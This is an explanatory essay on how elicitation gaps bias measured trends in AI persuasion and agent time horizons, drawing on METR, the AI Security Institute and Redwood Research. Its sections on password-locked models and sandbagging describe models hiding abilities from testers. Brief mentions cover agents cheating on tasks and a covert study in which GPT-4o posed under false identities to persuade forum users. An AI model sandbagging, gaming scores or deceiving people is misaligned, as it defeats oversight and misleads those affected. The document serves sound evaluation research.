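# Unequal elicitation gaps in measured AI persuasion and agentic capability

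## How AI persuasion and agent ability are measured

AI persuasion is the use of an AI model to change what people think, usually through writing or conversation. Agent ability is a model's capacity to complete multi-step computer tasks on its own, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. Researchers measure persuasion in experiments on people, much as political scientists test a campaign advertisement. They measure agent ability with sets of tasks, most of which a computer can grade. Each method produces a trend over successive models, and forecasters use both trends to predict which ability will become dangerous first.

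### Models, training and scaffolds

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes which token, a short word or part of a longer one, is likely to come next. It repeats this step to produce answers, arguments or computer code. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Later training includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests or soften its answers to them. A model asked for messages to frighten voters away from the polls may refuse, or write a bland text that includes both sides. Developers sometimes also keep a helpful-only model, which they trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. They use it mostly for internal tests, since it lets a tester see how well a model does something without having to get past a refusal.

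On its own, a language model only produces text. To work as an agent, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it plan, use tools and act in repeated steps. The scaffold gives the model a task, then runs the commands it writes and returns the results until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Inference compute is the computing the model uses during this work rather than in training. Testers often measure it in tokens, and a model uses more of them when it writes out long reasoning or makes ten attempts instead of one.

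### A persuasion experiment

In a typical experiment, participants read a statement such as "the government should raise the tax on fuel" and rate their agreement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to two groups. One group talks with a model instructed to argue for the statement. The control group talks with the model about something unrelated, or has no conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average shift in the first group minus the average shift in the control group, in percentage points.

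Suppose that 1,000 people take part, 500 in each group, with these invented results:

| Group | Average before | Average after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the model about the tax | 46 | 55 | +9 |
| Control | 47 | 48 | +1 |

The persuasive effect is 9 − 1 = 8 percentage points. The control group matters because ratings drift for reasons unrelated to the model. People reconsider when asked a question again, and some guess what the researchers hope to see. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the researchers can attribute the remaining 8 points to the conversation.

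If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points in each group, the standard error of this effect is √(20²/500 + 20²/500), or about 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5.5 to 10.5. A newer model that scored 10 points with another 500 people would not be clearly more persuasive than the first. Detecting trends in persuasion therefore requires large samples.

The number also covers only what people say just after a conversation, so researchers have to ask again weeks later to find out whether the change lasts. It doesn't measure whether people vote or buy differently. The scale has a ceiling too, since a person who starts at 95 can move up by only five points. The average normally includes every conversation, even those in which the model declined to argue or argued half-heartedly.

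### From human working time to a time horizon

The best-known measure of agent ability is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to track progress over many years on a single scale, human working time. An ordinary benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, cannot do this because it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones.

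The method starts with tasks of very different lengths, and Kwa and colleagues used 170 of them. Sixty-six were single steps lasting one to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 took between a minute and around 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the worker infers from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. The last seven were machine learning research problems, each meant to take an expert about eight hours.

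METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people take one, two and 16 hours, their ordinary average is 6.3 hours but their geometric mean is 3.2, so one very slow worker counts for less. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

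These workers start each task without prior context. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. A two-hour task in the suite is therefore closer to what a new freelancer can do in two hours than to what an experienced employee can.

METR's staff next try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix faults unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger test set, with limits on time and tokens. Afterwards, they look for runs in which the model got its score by cheating and check whether it had enough tokens.

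That leaves a record of successes and failures on tasks of known length, to which METR fits a logistic curve. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so fitting the curve yields the horizon directly. Take an invented model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6. The curve gives it a 92% chance on a 15-minute task, 77% at one hour, 50% at four hours and 23% at 16. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, each doubling of length counts as an equal step. The length at which this model succeeds 80% of the time is only 48 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio in real models.

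A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

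Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In an interview with Filan (2026), *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein of METR said the suite focuses on these areas because the dangers that most concern METR depend on these skills, developers put much of their effort into them, and a program can check the answers. He accepted as basically legitimate the objection that such a suite overstates what models can do in other areas.

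### The trend as of November 2026

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. In the original 2025 estimate, now outdated, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Models soon became too capable for the original tasks to measure well. METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January, and that change alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even on the larger suite. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can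 finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to a report by the news outlet The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of task they can finish keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubled every seven months.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a re-analysis that allows for uncertainty in the human timings, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between workers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That is a concern for the new suite, where the human times are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. The re-analysis could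 not test whether METR timed stronger workers on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could bias the growth rate.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may also differ in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A run of fast doublings can partly reflect which part of the scale models are crossing.

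METR also found that models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design evaluations for its own researchers, and the staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. The report points to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, as a reason for the uneven progress. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer at once, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a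 research direction.

Models show a similar shortfall in everyday work. Faisal reports a calculation by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their internal use of AI. Naam estimated that the real tasks models complete 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. Some of the difference is probably due to METR's tasks being self-contained and clearly specified, which office work rarely is. Still, the difference is a reason to treat METR's time horizons as results about one kind of work.

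### Why the two trends are compared

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The order affects which dangers would appear first. If persuasion develops first, the early harms are likely to be fraud, political manipulation and undue influence over individual users, from systems that still depend on people for most tasks. If agent ability develops first, the early harms are more likely to come from cyberattacks that need little human help, or from AI research that moves faster than its overseers can follow. Many developers have promised to tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, so a mistake about the order could lead them to delay the safeguards needed first.

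Neither measure captures exactly what Altman was talking about. A time horizon on software tasks is a partial stand-in for general intelligence, and a shift in stated attitudes is evidence of superhuman persuasion only when skilled human persuaders have taken the same test. The measures also use different units, percentage points of attitude change and hours of human work, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Researchers can instead compare how each measure changes from one generation of models to the next, or when each passes a human benchmark.

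Comparing measured trends in persuasion and agent ability assumes that the tests capture about the same share of what models can do in each area. This assumption may not hold, because safety training can lower a persuasion score, while better scaffolds and more inference compute can raise an agent score without any change to the model. Do the tests underestimate the two abilities by different amounts, enough to give a false picture of which is advancing faster, and if so, is the error in a predictable direction?

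## What counts as a model's latent ability

A test score depends on the model and on how hard the testers worked to get a good result from it. That work is elicitation, and it includes prompting, scaffolding, extra computing and further training. Write S(m, e) for the score of model m under elicitation e. The measured capability is S(m, e_test), the score under the conditions of the actual test. The latent capability is the score the same model could reach under a stated, stronger level of elicitation, e*. The elicitation gap is the difference:

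gap = S(m, e*) − S(m, e_test)

The gap has no size until someone specifies e*. Take an invented model whose persuasive effect researchers measure in three ways:

| Level of elicitation | Persuasive effect (points) | Gap from the plain test |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, plain prompt | 6 | 0 |
| Helpful-only model, good prompt and scaffold | 9 | 3 |
| Helpful-only model, fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | 13 | 7 |

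Two critics can both be right if one says the plain test missed three points and the other says it missed seven, because they have different users in mind. The best result so far, 13 points, is only a lower limit on what the model could do, since somebody may later find a better prompt or training method. For time horizons, it makes more sense to measure the gap in doublings than in hours. If a better scaffold raises a horizon from two hours to eight, the gap is two doublings.

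### Choosing the level

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, lists the usual elicitation techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers write prompts that encourage a model to plan, give it tools such as a command line or the internet, put it in a scaffold, or have several copies criticize each other's work. They may also generate many answers and keep the best. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

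The institute's staff follow a checklist in which they set a baseline, run a pilot study, look for glaring failures they can fix, and report both the techniques that helped and those that didn't. Even so, the institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. Equal effort on a persuasion test and a coding test could therefore get closer to the model's full ability in one than in the other.

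Testers choose a level based on whose behavior they want to predict. The institute uses elicitation to represent malicious users who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. A lone fraudster with a chatbot subscription corresponds to the first row of the table above, while a well-funded state agency could probably reach the last row.

### Willingness and ability

A model can also score badly because it didn't try. Suppose it argues in earnest in a share q of its conversations, with an average effect of a, and has an average effect of b in the rest. Its measured effect is then

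qa + (1 − q)b

With q = 0.6, a = 10 and b = 0, the experiment gives 6 points. A helpful-only version that always tries and argues equally well would score 10, so the four-point gap comes entirely from willingness. If a better prompt then raised the effect of an earnest conversation from 10 to 12, the extra two points would come from ability the earlier prompt had not brought out.

Researchers cannot measure a model's latent ability by discarding its refusals and averaging the remaining results. The model may refuse most often on topics where people are easiest or hardest to persuade, so the remaining participants would no longer be comparable with the control group. Refusals are visible in a transcript, but a deliberately bland argument looks much like a weak one, and researchers need a comparison with a helpful-only model to tell them apart. Agent tests have the same problem, because an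 agent scores zero whether it declines a hacking task or tries and fails.

Some tests deliberately measure willingness. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, examines whether models try to persuade people of harmful things, regardless of whether they succeed. Success is hard to measure because experiments on people are expensive and raise ethical problems for topics such as terrorism, while simulated listeners are unrealistic. A low score on such a test suggests that a model's safeguards work, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone removed them.

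### When elicitation bounds what a model will do

Developers usually want a test to establish a level of dangerous performance that the model will not exceed in use. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines when a test can do this. It describes a capability evaluation in four steps. Testers choose a harm to measure, build a similar task that is safe to run, elicit the model's best performance on it, and extrapolate to the harm.

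Redwood argues that elicitation can set an upper limit on what particular people could get a model to do in a particular deployment, even though there might always be a better prompt. In what it calls human-bounding elicitation, a team of testers stands in for the people who might misuse the model. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who would try, and is more skilled. If that team can't get the model to do something dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either. The team could not stand in for the entire machine learning research community, which keeps inventing new methods. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests as methods improve and keep the model on its own servers so that it can respond to a bad result.

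The model itself may also do better in use than in testing because something in real inputs brings out behavior the test did not. Redwood calls the remedy generalization-bounding elicitation and considers two methods for it.

Prompting a helpful-only model takes less work, since the same model can be used for many tests. It works if whatever holds the model back also appears during helpful-only training, where the developer can train it away. Reluctance to cause harm probably does appear there, and including some dangerous tasks in the training is likely to remove it generally. The method fails if the model underperforms only on a few kinds of task that the training did not include.

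Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself deals with that case, but it needs a training signal that rewards better performance than the model already shows, so people must be able to demonstrate or at least recognize good performance. Redwood points out that agents working on machine learning research problems checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the humans might do worse than one using its own approach.

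This condition is harder to meet for persuasion than for programming. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Training a model on transcripts of expert human persuaders may therefore be a poor way to find out how persuasive it could become. A developer could instead reward the model for measured attitude change, but each reward would require a conversation with a person. In programming, a computer can supply the reward by running the code.

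### Abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers can check whether elicitation works by hiding an ability and trying to recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the programming version, a seven-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a one-billion-parameter model. Other versions covered mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the model's score with the password as the benchmark for full recovery.

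Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance, often with a single demonstration on tasks with long written answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Training on one subject also unlocked others, even those locked with different passwords. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When they came from a weaker model, the score stayed below its known ceiling however many the researchers used.

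Reinforcement learning without demonstrations recovered most of the locked model's ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model so bad at the subject that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

These were small models with a simple lock. *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, introduced a stronger lock using a technique called circuit breaking. This technique trains both the model's output and its internal representations to differ when the password is absent, as *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the ability from both kinds of locked model, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did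 not. On programming, only fine-tuning could unlock the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, and *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

A low score after prompting alone is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, though how weak depends on the task. A low score after fine-tuning on good demonstrations is considerably stronger evidence. But the password locks were artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models could follow a simple rule about the password, and that they had trained the strong behavior before hiding it, which may have made it easier to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Models might also underperform on their own initiative, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions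 that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from these.

An ordinary test has no password that unlocks the model's full ability for comparison. If fine-tuning adds four points to a persuasion score and then stops helping, the testers cannot tell whether they have reached the model's ceiling or run out of good training data.

### Revealing an ability or adding one

Greenblatt and colleagues knew the ability was there because they had hidden it themselves. But when a company fine-tunes a small model on thousands of persuasive conversations and the model's score rises, the training may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one.

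One informal test of whether an ability is latent is whether a reasonable prompt would bring it out. The prompt must not supply the ability itself, so it can ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly treats an ability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. That rule is clear, but it classifies the password results awkwardly, because a single demonstration counts as training even though nobody would say that it taught a model to program.

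Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much the model had to absorb. Before training on each example, they record the model's loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's predictions. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. They then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples and add up the differences:

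EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_final is the finished model's loss. Suppose two models both start at 1 bit per example and finish at 0.1 after 100 examples. The first reaches 0.1 after three examples, so it has absorbed 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 and absorbs about 45 bits. A test before and after training would show the same improvement in both, but the first model probably had most of the ability already. But a model can also improve quickly at the start just by learning the expected format of the answers.

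In practice, the difference is a matter of degree. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed models as they learned to match medical terms with their reference codes. The models learned a pair much faster if earlier training had already left them with a weak association between the term and its code.

Fine-tuning for persuasion probably both brings out latent ability and teaches new ability. A language model can already write arguments and recall many facts, but it may lack information about which of them move people. If a few dozen conversations produced most of the gain, and the gain carried over to topics outside the training data, that would suggest the training mostly brought out existing ability. The bit count alone could not settle the question, because it measures how well a model predicts the text of a conversation, not how much the listener's views change.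 The distinction matters mainly because of the resources required. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a model a new one is harder. A study doesn't have to decide whether the ability was latent if it reports the fine-tuned score as a separate level and states how much data and computing the fine-tuning used.

Search tools raise a similar question. The AI Security Institute counts tools as elicitation, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues say that tools can expand what a system is able to do, and that fine-tuning a model gives no estimate of how much. A search engine resembles the dictionary in the prompt because it supplies facts the model may not have, but the model still has to decide what to look up and how to use what it finds. It seems most accurate to credit the result to the model and the tool together,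 and to give successive models the same tool so that changes in the score come from the models. This matters for persuasion as well as coding, because Hackenburg and colleagues traced much of the AI systems' advantage to how quickly they deployed large amounts of information, and coached experts could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length.

The hardest case is an ability that appears only with much more computing. Suppose a model solves a programming task once in 1,000 attempts. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If a program can check the answers, the user keeps the one that works, and the ability is real at that budget. Without a checker, the user has perhaps one good answer among 999 bad ones and no way to find it. Persuasion is usually closer to the case without a checker, since a campaign can't hold 1,000 conversations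 with the same voter and keep the best. Whether an ability that needs 1,000 times more computing counts as latent depends on whether the task allows checking and whether anyone likely to misuse the model could pay for the computing, so e* has to include the budget.

### The gap between test and world

An elicitation gap means that a test score understates what the model could do. A score can also overstate what the model achieves in practice when the test is easier than real life. The two gaps are separate, and one model can have both.

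Persuasion is a clear example. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested also raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did. Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds almost no sign of such persuasive power outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by around four points. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, 1.7% replied. Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments, unlike voters, have agreed to give the AI their attention.

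Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is modest given that a language model makes the conversation itself almost free.

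The election results are weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and most of the money paid for advertisements rather than conversations. A randomized experiment gives stronger support. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The stealthy chatbot's small effect is therefore little evidence of how well a model can argue when someone is willing to listen.

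A model can also show more ability in real conditions than in a test. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on arguments from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Contractors working for OpenAI rated its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. When researchers in Zurich covertly ran it on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile. The comparison is loose, because the contractors rated the quality of arguments, while the Zurich result was based on whether users changed their minds. The covert accounts also used false identities, such as a trauma counselor, which few laboratory studies would permit.

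For agents, the best evidence comes from companies that track their own use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them, excluding cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but someone had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

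OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may reflect better choices about what to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports 79% success at checking training runs and 75% failure on complex code for running models.

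Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. The 33-fold difference for OpenAI mentioned earlier comes from this comparison, using the same models at 80% success. When Naam instead uses the extrapolated 26.7-hour horizon of the best model available on September 1, the ratio becomes 133.

The size of the difference also depends on the success rate used. The 33-fold difference was between an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and an extrapolated one of nearly nine hours. At 50% success, the internal horizon is perhaps two to three hours, judging by the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. The extrapolated horizon becomes about 44 hours, using the fivefold ratio that Kwa and colleagues found between 50% and 80% horizons. The difference then shrinks to roughly 15- to 22-fold, which is still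 large, and the messiness of real work may not account for all of it. METR picks a scaffold to suit each model, but researchers at work don't, so weaker elicitation in daily use may explain some of the difference.

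## How gaps between measured and latent ability distort trends

For a trend across models, the size of the elicitation gap matters less than whether it changes. If every model's score is too low by the same amount, the trend line is too low but has the right slope. If the scores understate newer models' ability by more than older models', the line is also too flat.

### From a gap to a growth rate

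Let M be the measured capability of the best model at some date, L its latent capability and g the elicitation gap, all on one scale. By the definition of the gap,

M = L − g

Because this holds at every date, it also holds for changes between dates. With a prime for growth per year,

M′ = L′ − g′

If the gap stays the same size, g′ is zero and measured growth equals latent growth. The test then has level bias, meaning that it mismeasures the level of the ability but not its growth rate. If the gap changes, the test also has slope bias. A widening gap makes progress look slower than it is, and a closing gap makes it look faster.

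Latent capability is defined at a particular level of elicitation, e*. An analyst can hold e* fixed, for instance with one scaffold and one token budget for all models, or set it to the best method known at each date. In the second case, latent growth includes progress in elicitation as well as in the models. Either definition works if the analyst uses it throughout for both persuasion and agentic capability.

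Now write A for agents and P for persuasion. If both abilities had a common scale, the error in "agent growth minus persuasion growth" would be

(M′_A − M′_P) − (L′_A − L′_P) = g′_P − g′_A

The comparison overstates agentic progress relative to persuasion when the persuasion gap grows faster than the agent gap, and understates it when the persuasion gap grows more slowly. If both gaps widen at the same speed, their effects on the comparison cancel out, even if each gap badly distorts its own trend.

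The two trends have no common scale, but dividing by latent growth removes the units:

M′ / L′ = 1 − g′ / L′

A ratio of 1 means that the measured trend has the right slope. A ratio of 0.5 means that it shows half the real growth. Here is an invented example:

| | Agents (doublings a year) | Persuasion (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent growth | 2 | 2 |
| Growth of the gap | −0.5 | +1 |
| Measured growth | 2.5 | 1 |
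| Measured ÷ latent growth | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The elicitation gap for agents is closing, so a time horizon that actually doubles every six months appears to double every 4.8 months, or 1.25 times as fast. Measurements capture only half of the growth in persuasion because that gap is widening. The measured ratio of agent growth to persuasion growth is therefore 1.25 / 0.5 = 2.5 times the true ratio, regardless of how doublings are converted to points.

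A closing gap adds to measured growth only until it has closed. If the agent gap in this example starts at one doubling, it closes after two years, and measured growth then falls from 2.5 doublings a year to 2. The chart would show a slowdown even though the models were improving as fast as before.

A sudden change in the gap also distorts the measured trend, and it distorts a short series much more than a long one. If testers adopt a better scaffold between two measurements and it narrows the gap by one doubling, the measured growth rate rises by 0.2 doublings a year when the measurements are five years apart, and by a full doubling a year when they are one year apart.

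### When a constant gap is not constant

Whether a gap is constant depends on the scale. If an agent's measured horizon is always half its latent horizon, the gap is always one doubling, but in hours it grows from one hour when the latent horizon is two hours to eight hours when it is 16. Plotting horizons on a logarithmic axis turns this error into pure level bias.

Refusals can have a similar effect on measured persuasion. Suppose successive models argue in earnest in 60% of conversations and have no effect in the rest. If the average effect of an earnest conversation rises from 10 points to 15, the measured effect rises from 6 to 9. The gap between the two widens from 4 points to 6, so the measured effect grows by 3 points instead of 5. Both effects still grow by 50%, so the measured percentage growth is correct. It would be wrong if willingness also changed. If the newer model argued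 in earnest in only 40% of conversations, its measured effect would still be 6 points, and the trend would look flat even though the underlying ability had risen by half.

A report on persuasion trends should therefore give growth in both points and percent. If the two measures lead to different conclusions about which ability is advancing faster, the answer depends on the choice of scale as much as on the models.

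Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly to comparing growth rates. Such comparisons need an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If ability were proportional to the time horizon in hours, for example, the step from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be larger than all earlier progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is a little over one doubling. Test scores can usually still rank two models, but they can't by themselves show how much better one is.

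The objection also applies to the ratio M′/L′, because dividing removes the units but does not make the steps equal. Still, the logarithmic scale seems to be a reasonable approximation, at least for software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability from its whole pattern of successes and failures, without converting the result back into human time. After rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons, despite the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. They warn, however, that tasks longer than those in the current suite may not follow the same pattern.

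### Which ability crosses a threshold first

Level bias alone can give the wrong date for crossing a threshold, such as a score that triggers stronger safeguards. When latent capability reaches the threshold, the measured score is still short of it by g. With a constant gap, the score makes up the difference at the rate of latent growth, so

delay = g / L′

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues used the same reasoning to defend their forecasts. They estimated that a tenfold error in time horizons would move the arrival of a given ability by only about two years. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months per doubling. At the current 3.6 months per doubling, the same error would move the arrival by 12 months.

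A given gap therefore causes a smaller timing error in a forecast when ability grows quickly than when it grows slowly. In the invented example, latent ability grows by two doublings a year for agents and two points a year for persuasion. If the gaps are constant at one doubling for agents and three points for persuasion, the delay is six months for agents and 18 months for persuasion. Suppose persuasion crosses its threshold in January and agents cross theirs in July. In the tests, agents cross the following January and persuasion crosses six months later. Persuasion appears to cross six months after agents when it actually crossed six months before them, even though both measured trends have the correct slope.

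In general, the tests reverse the order when the delay for the ability that really comes first exceeds the delay for the other by more than the first ability's lead.

Changing gaps can make this worse. If measured growth stays steady, the delay is then the gap at the true crossing divided by the measured growth rate. Suppose the gaps at that point are one doubling for agents and three points for persuasion, but change as in the table. The agent delay falls to 1 / 2.5 years, or 4.8 months, while the persuasion delay grows to 3 / 1 years, or 36 months. Persuasion now appears to cross about 25 months after agents.

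These calculations assume growth along a straight line. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's results, shows how much that assumption matters. It compares two definitions of an 80% horizon. The first is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. The second is the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task, which is much shorter because very hard tasks pull down the average success rate. For the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the re-analysis estimates the first at about 21 minutes and the second at about 0.8 minutes.

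That is a difference of 4.7 doublings. If horizons grow exponentially, doubling about every 4.3 months, switching from average tasks to random ones delays the predicted date of a one-month horizon by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. If growth is accelerating along a quadratic curve, the delay is only 11 months, from February 2028 to January 2029. Both curves fit the existing data about equally well, so it is unclear which delay is right.

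The post also concluded that METR's published 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR's staff replied that their method was closer to the random-task definition than the post had assumed, and its author accepted the correction. The size of the error in METR's figures is therefore uncertain, but the calculation still shows how a fixed difference in level turns into a delay.

### Level and slope errors in METR's data

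Mistakes in the human timings behind METR's horizons affect the trend by the same arithmetic as elicitation gaps. The systematic error in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis is a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. It shifts all models' horizons alike, so the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down without tilting, and the doubling time hardly changes. At the current growth rate, this error would move the date when models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

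Another variation included failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. This lengthens the task time estimates and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, or 0.36 to 0.56 doublings. Even if the oldest models got the smallest correction and the newest got the largest, growth over the whole period would increase by only a fifth of a doubling.

The doubling time held up because these errors affect old and new models similarly. An error that depends on task length would distort the doubling time more, since newer models' horizons depend more on the longer tasks. METR may have introduced such an error by timing stronger workers on harder tasks, though this is untested. Suppose METR's timings are right for one-hour tasks, but its 16-hour tasks would take a typical worker 32 hours. A model that advanced from the one-hour tasks to the long ones would have gained five doublings, but the chart would show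 four.

METR's enlargement of its task suite in January 2026 shows how small errors in level can add up to an error in slope. Most of the new time horizons fell within the old confidence intervals. But METR reported that the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. From the later of those GPT-4 versions to GPT-5, the time horizon doubled 4.0 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

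In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported another slope error in its own statistics. A penalty used in curve fitting had made every success curve too shallow. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which exaggerated growth. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and had less effect on earlier models.

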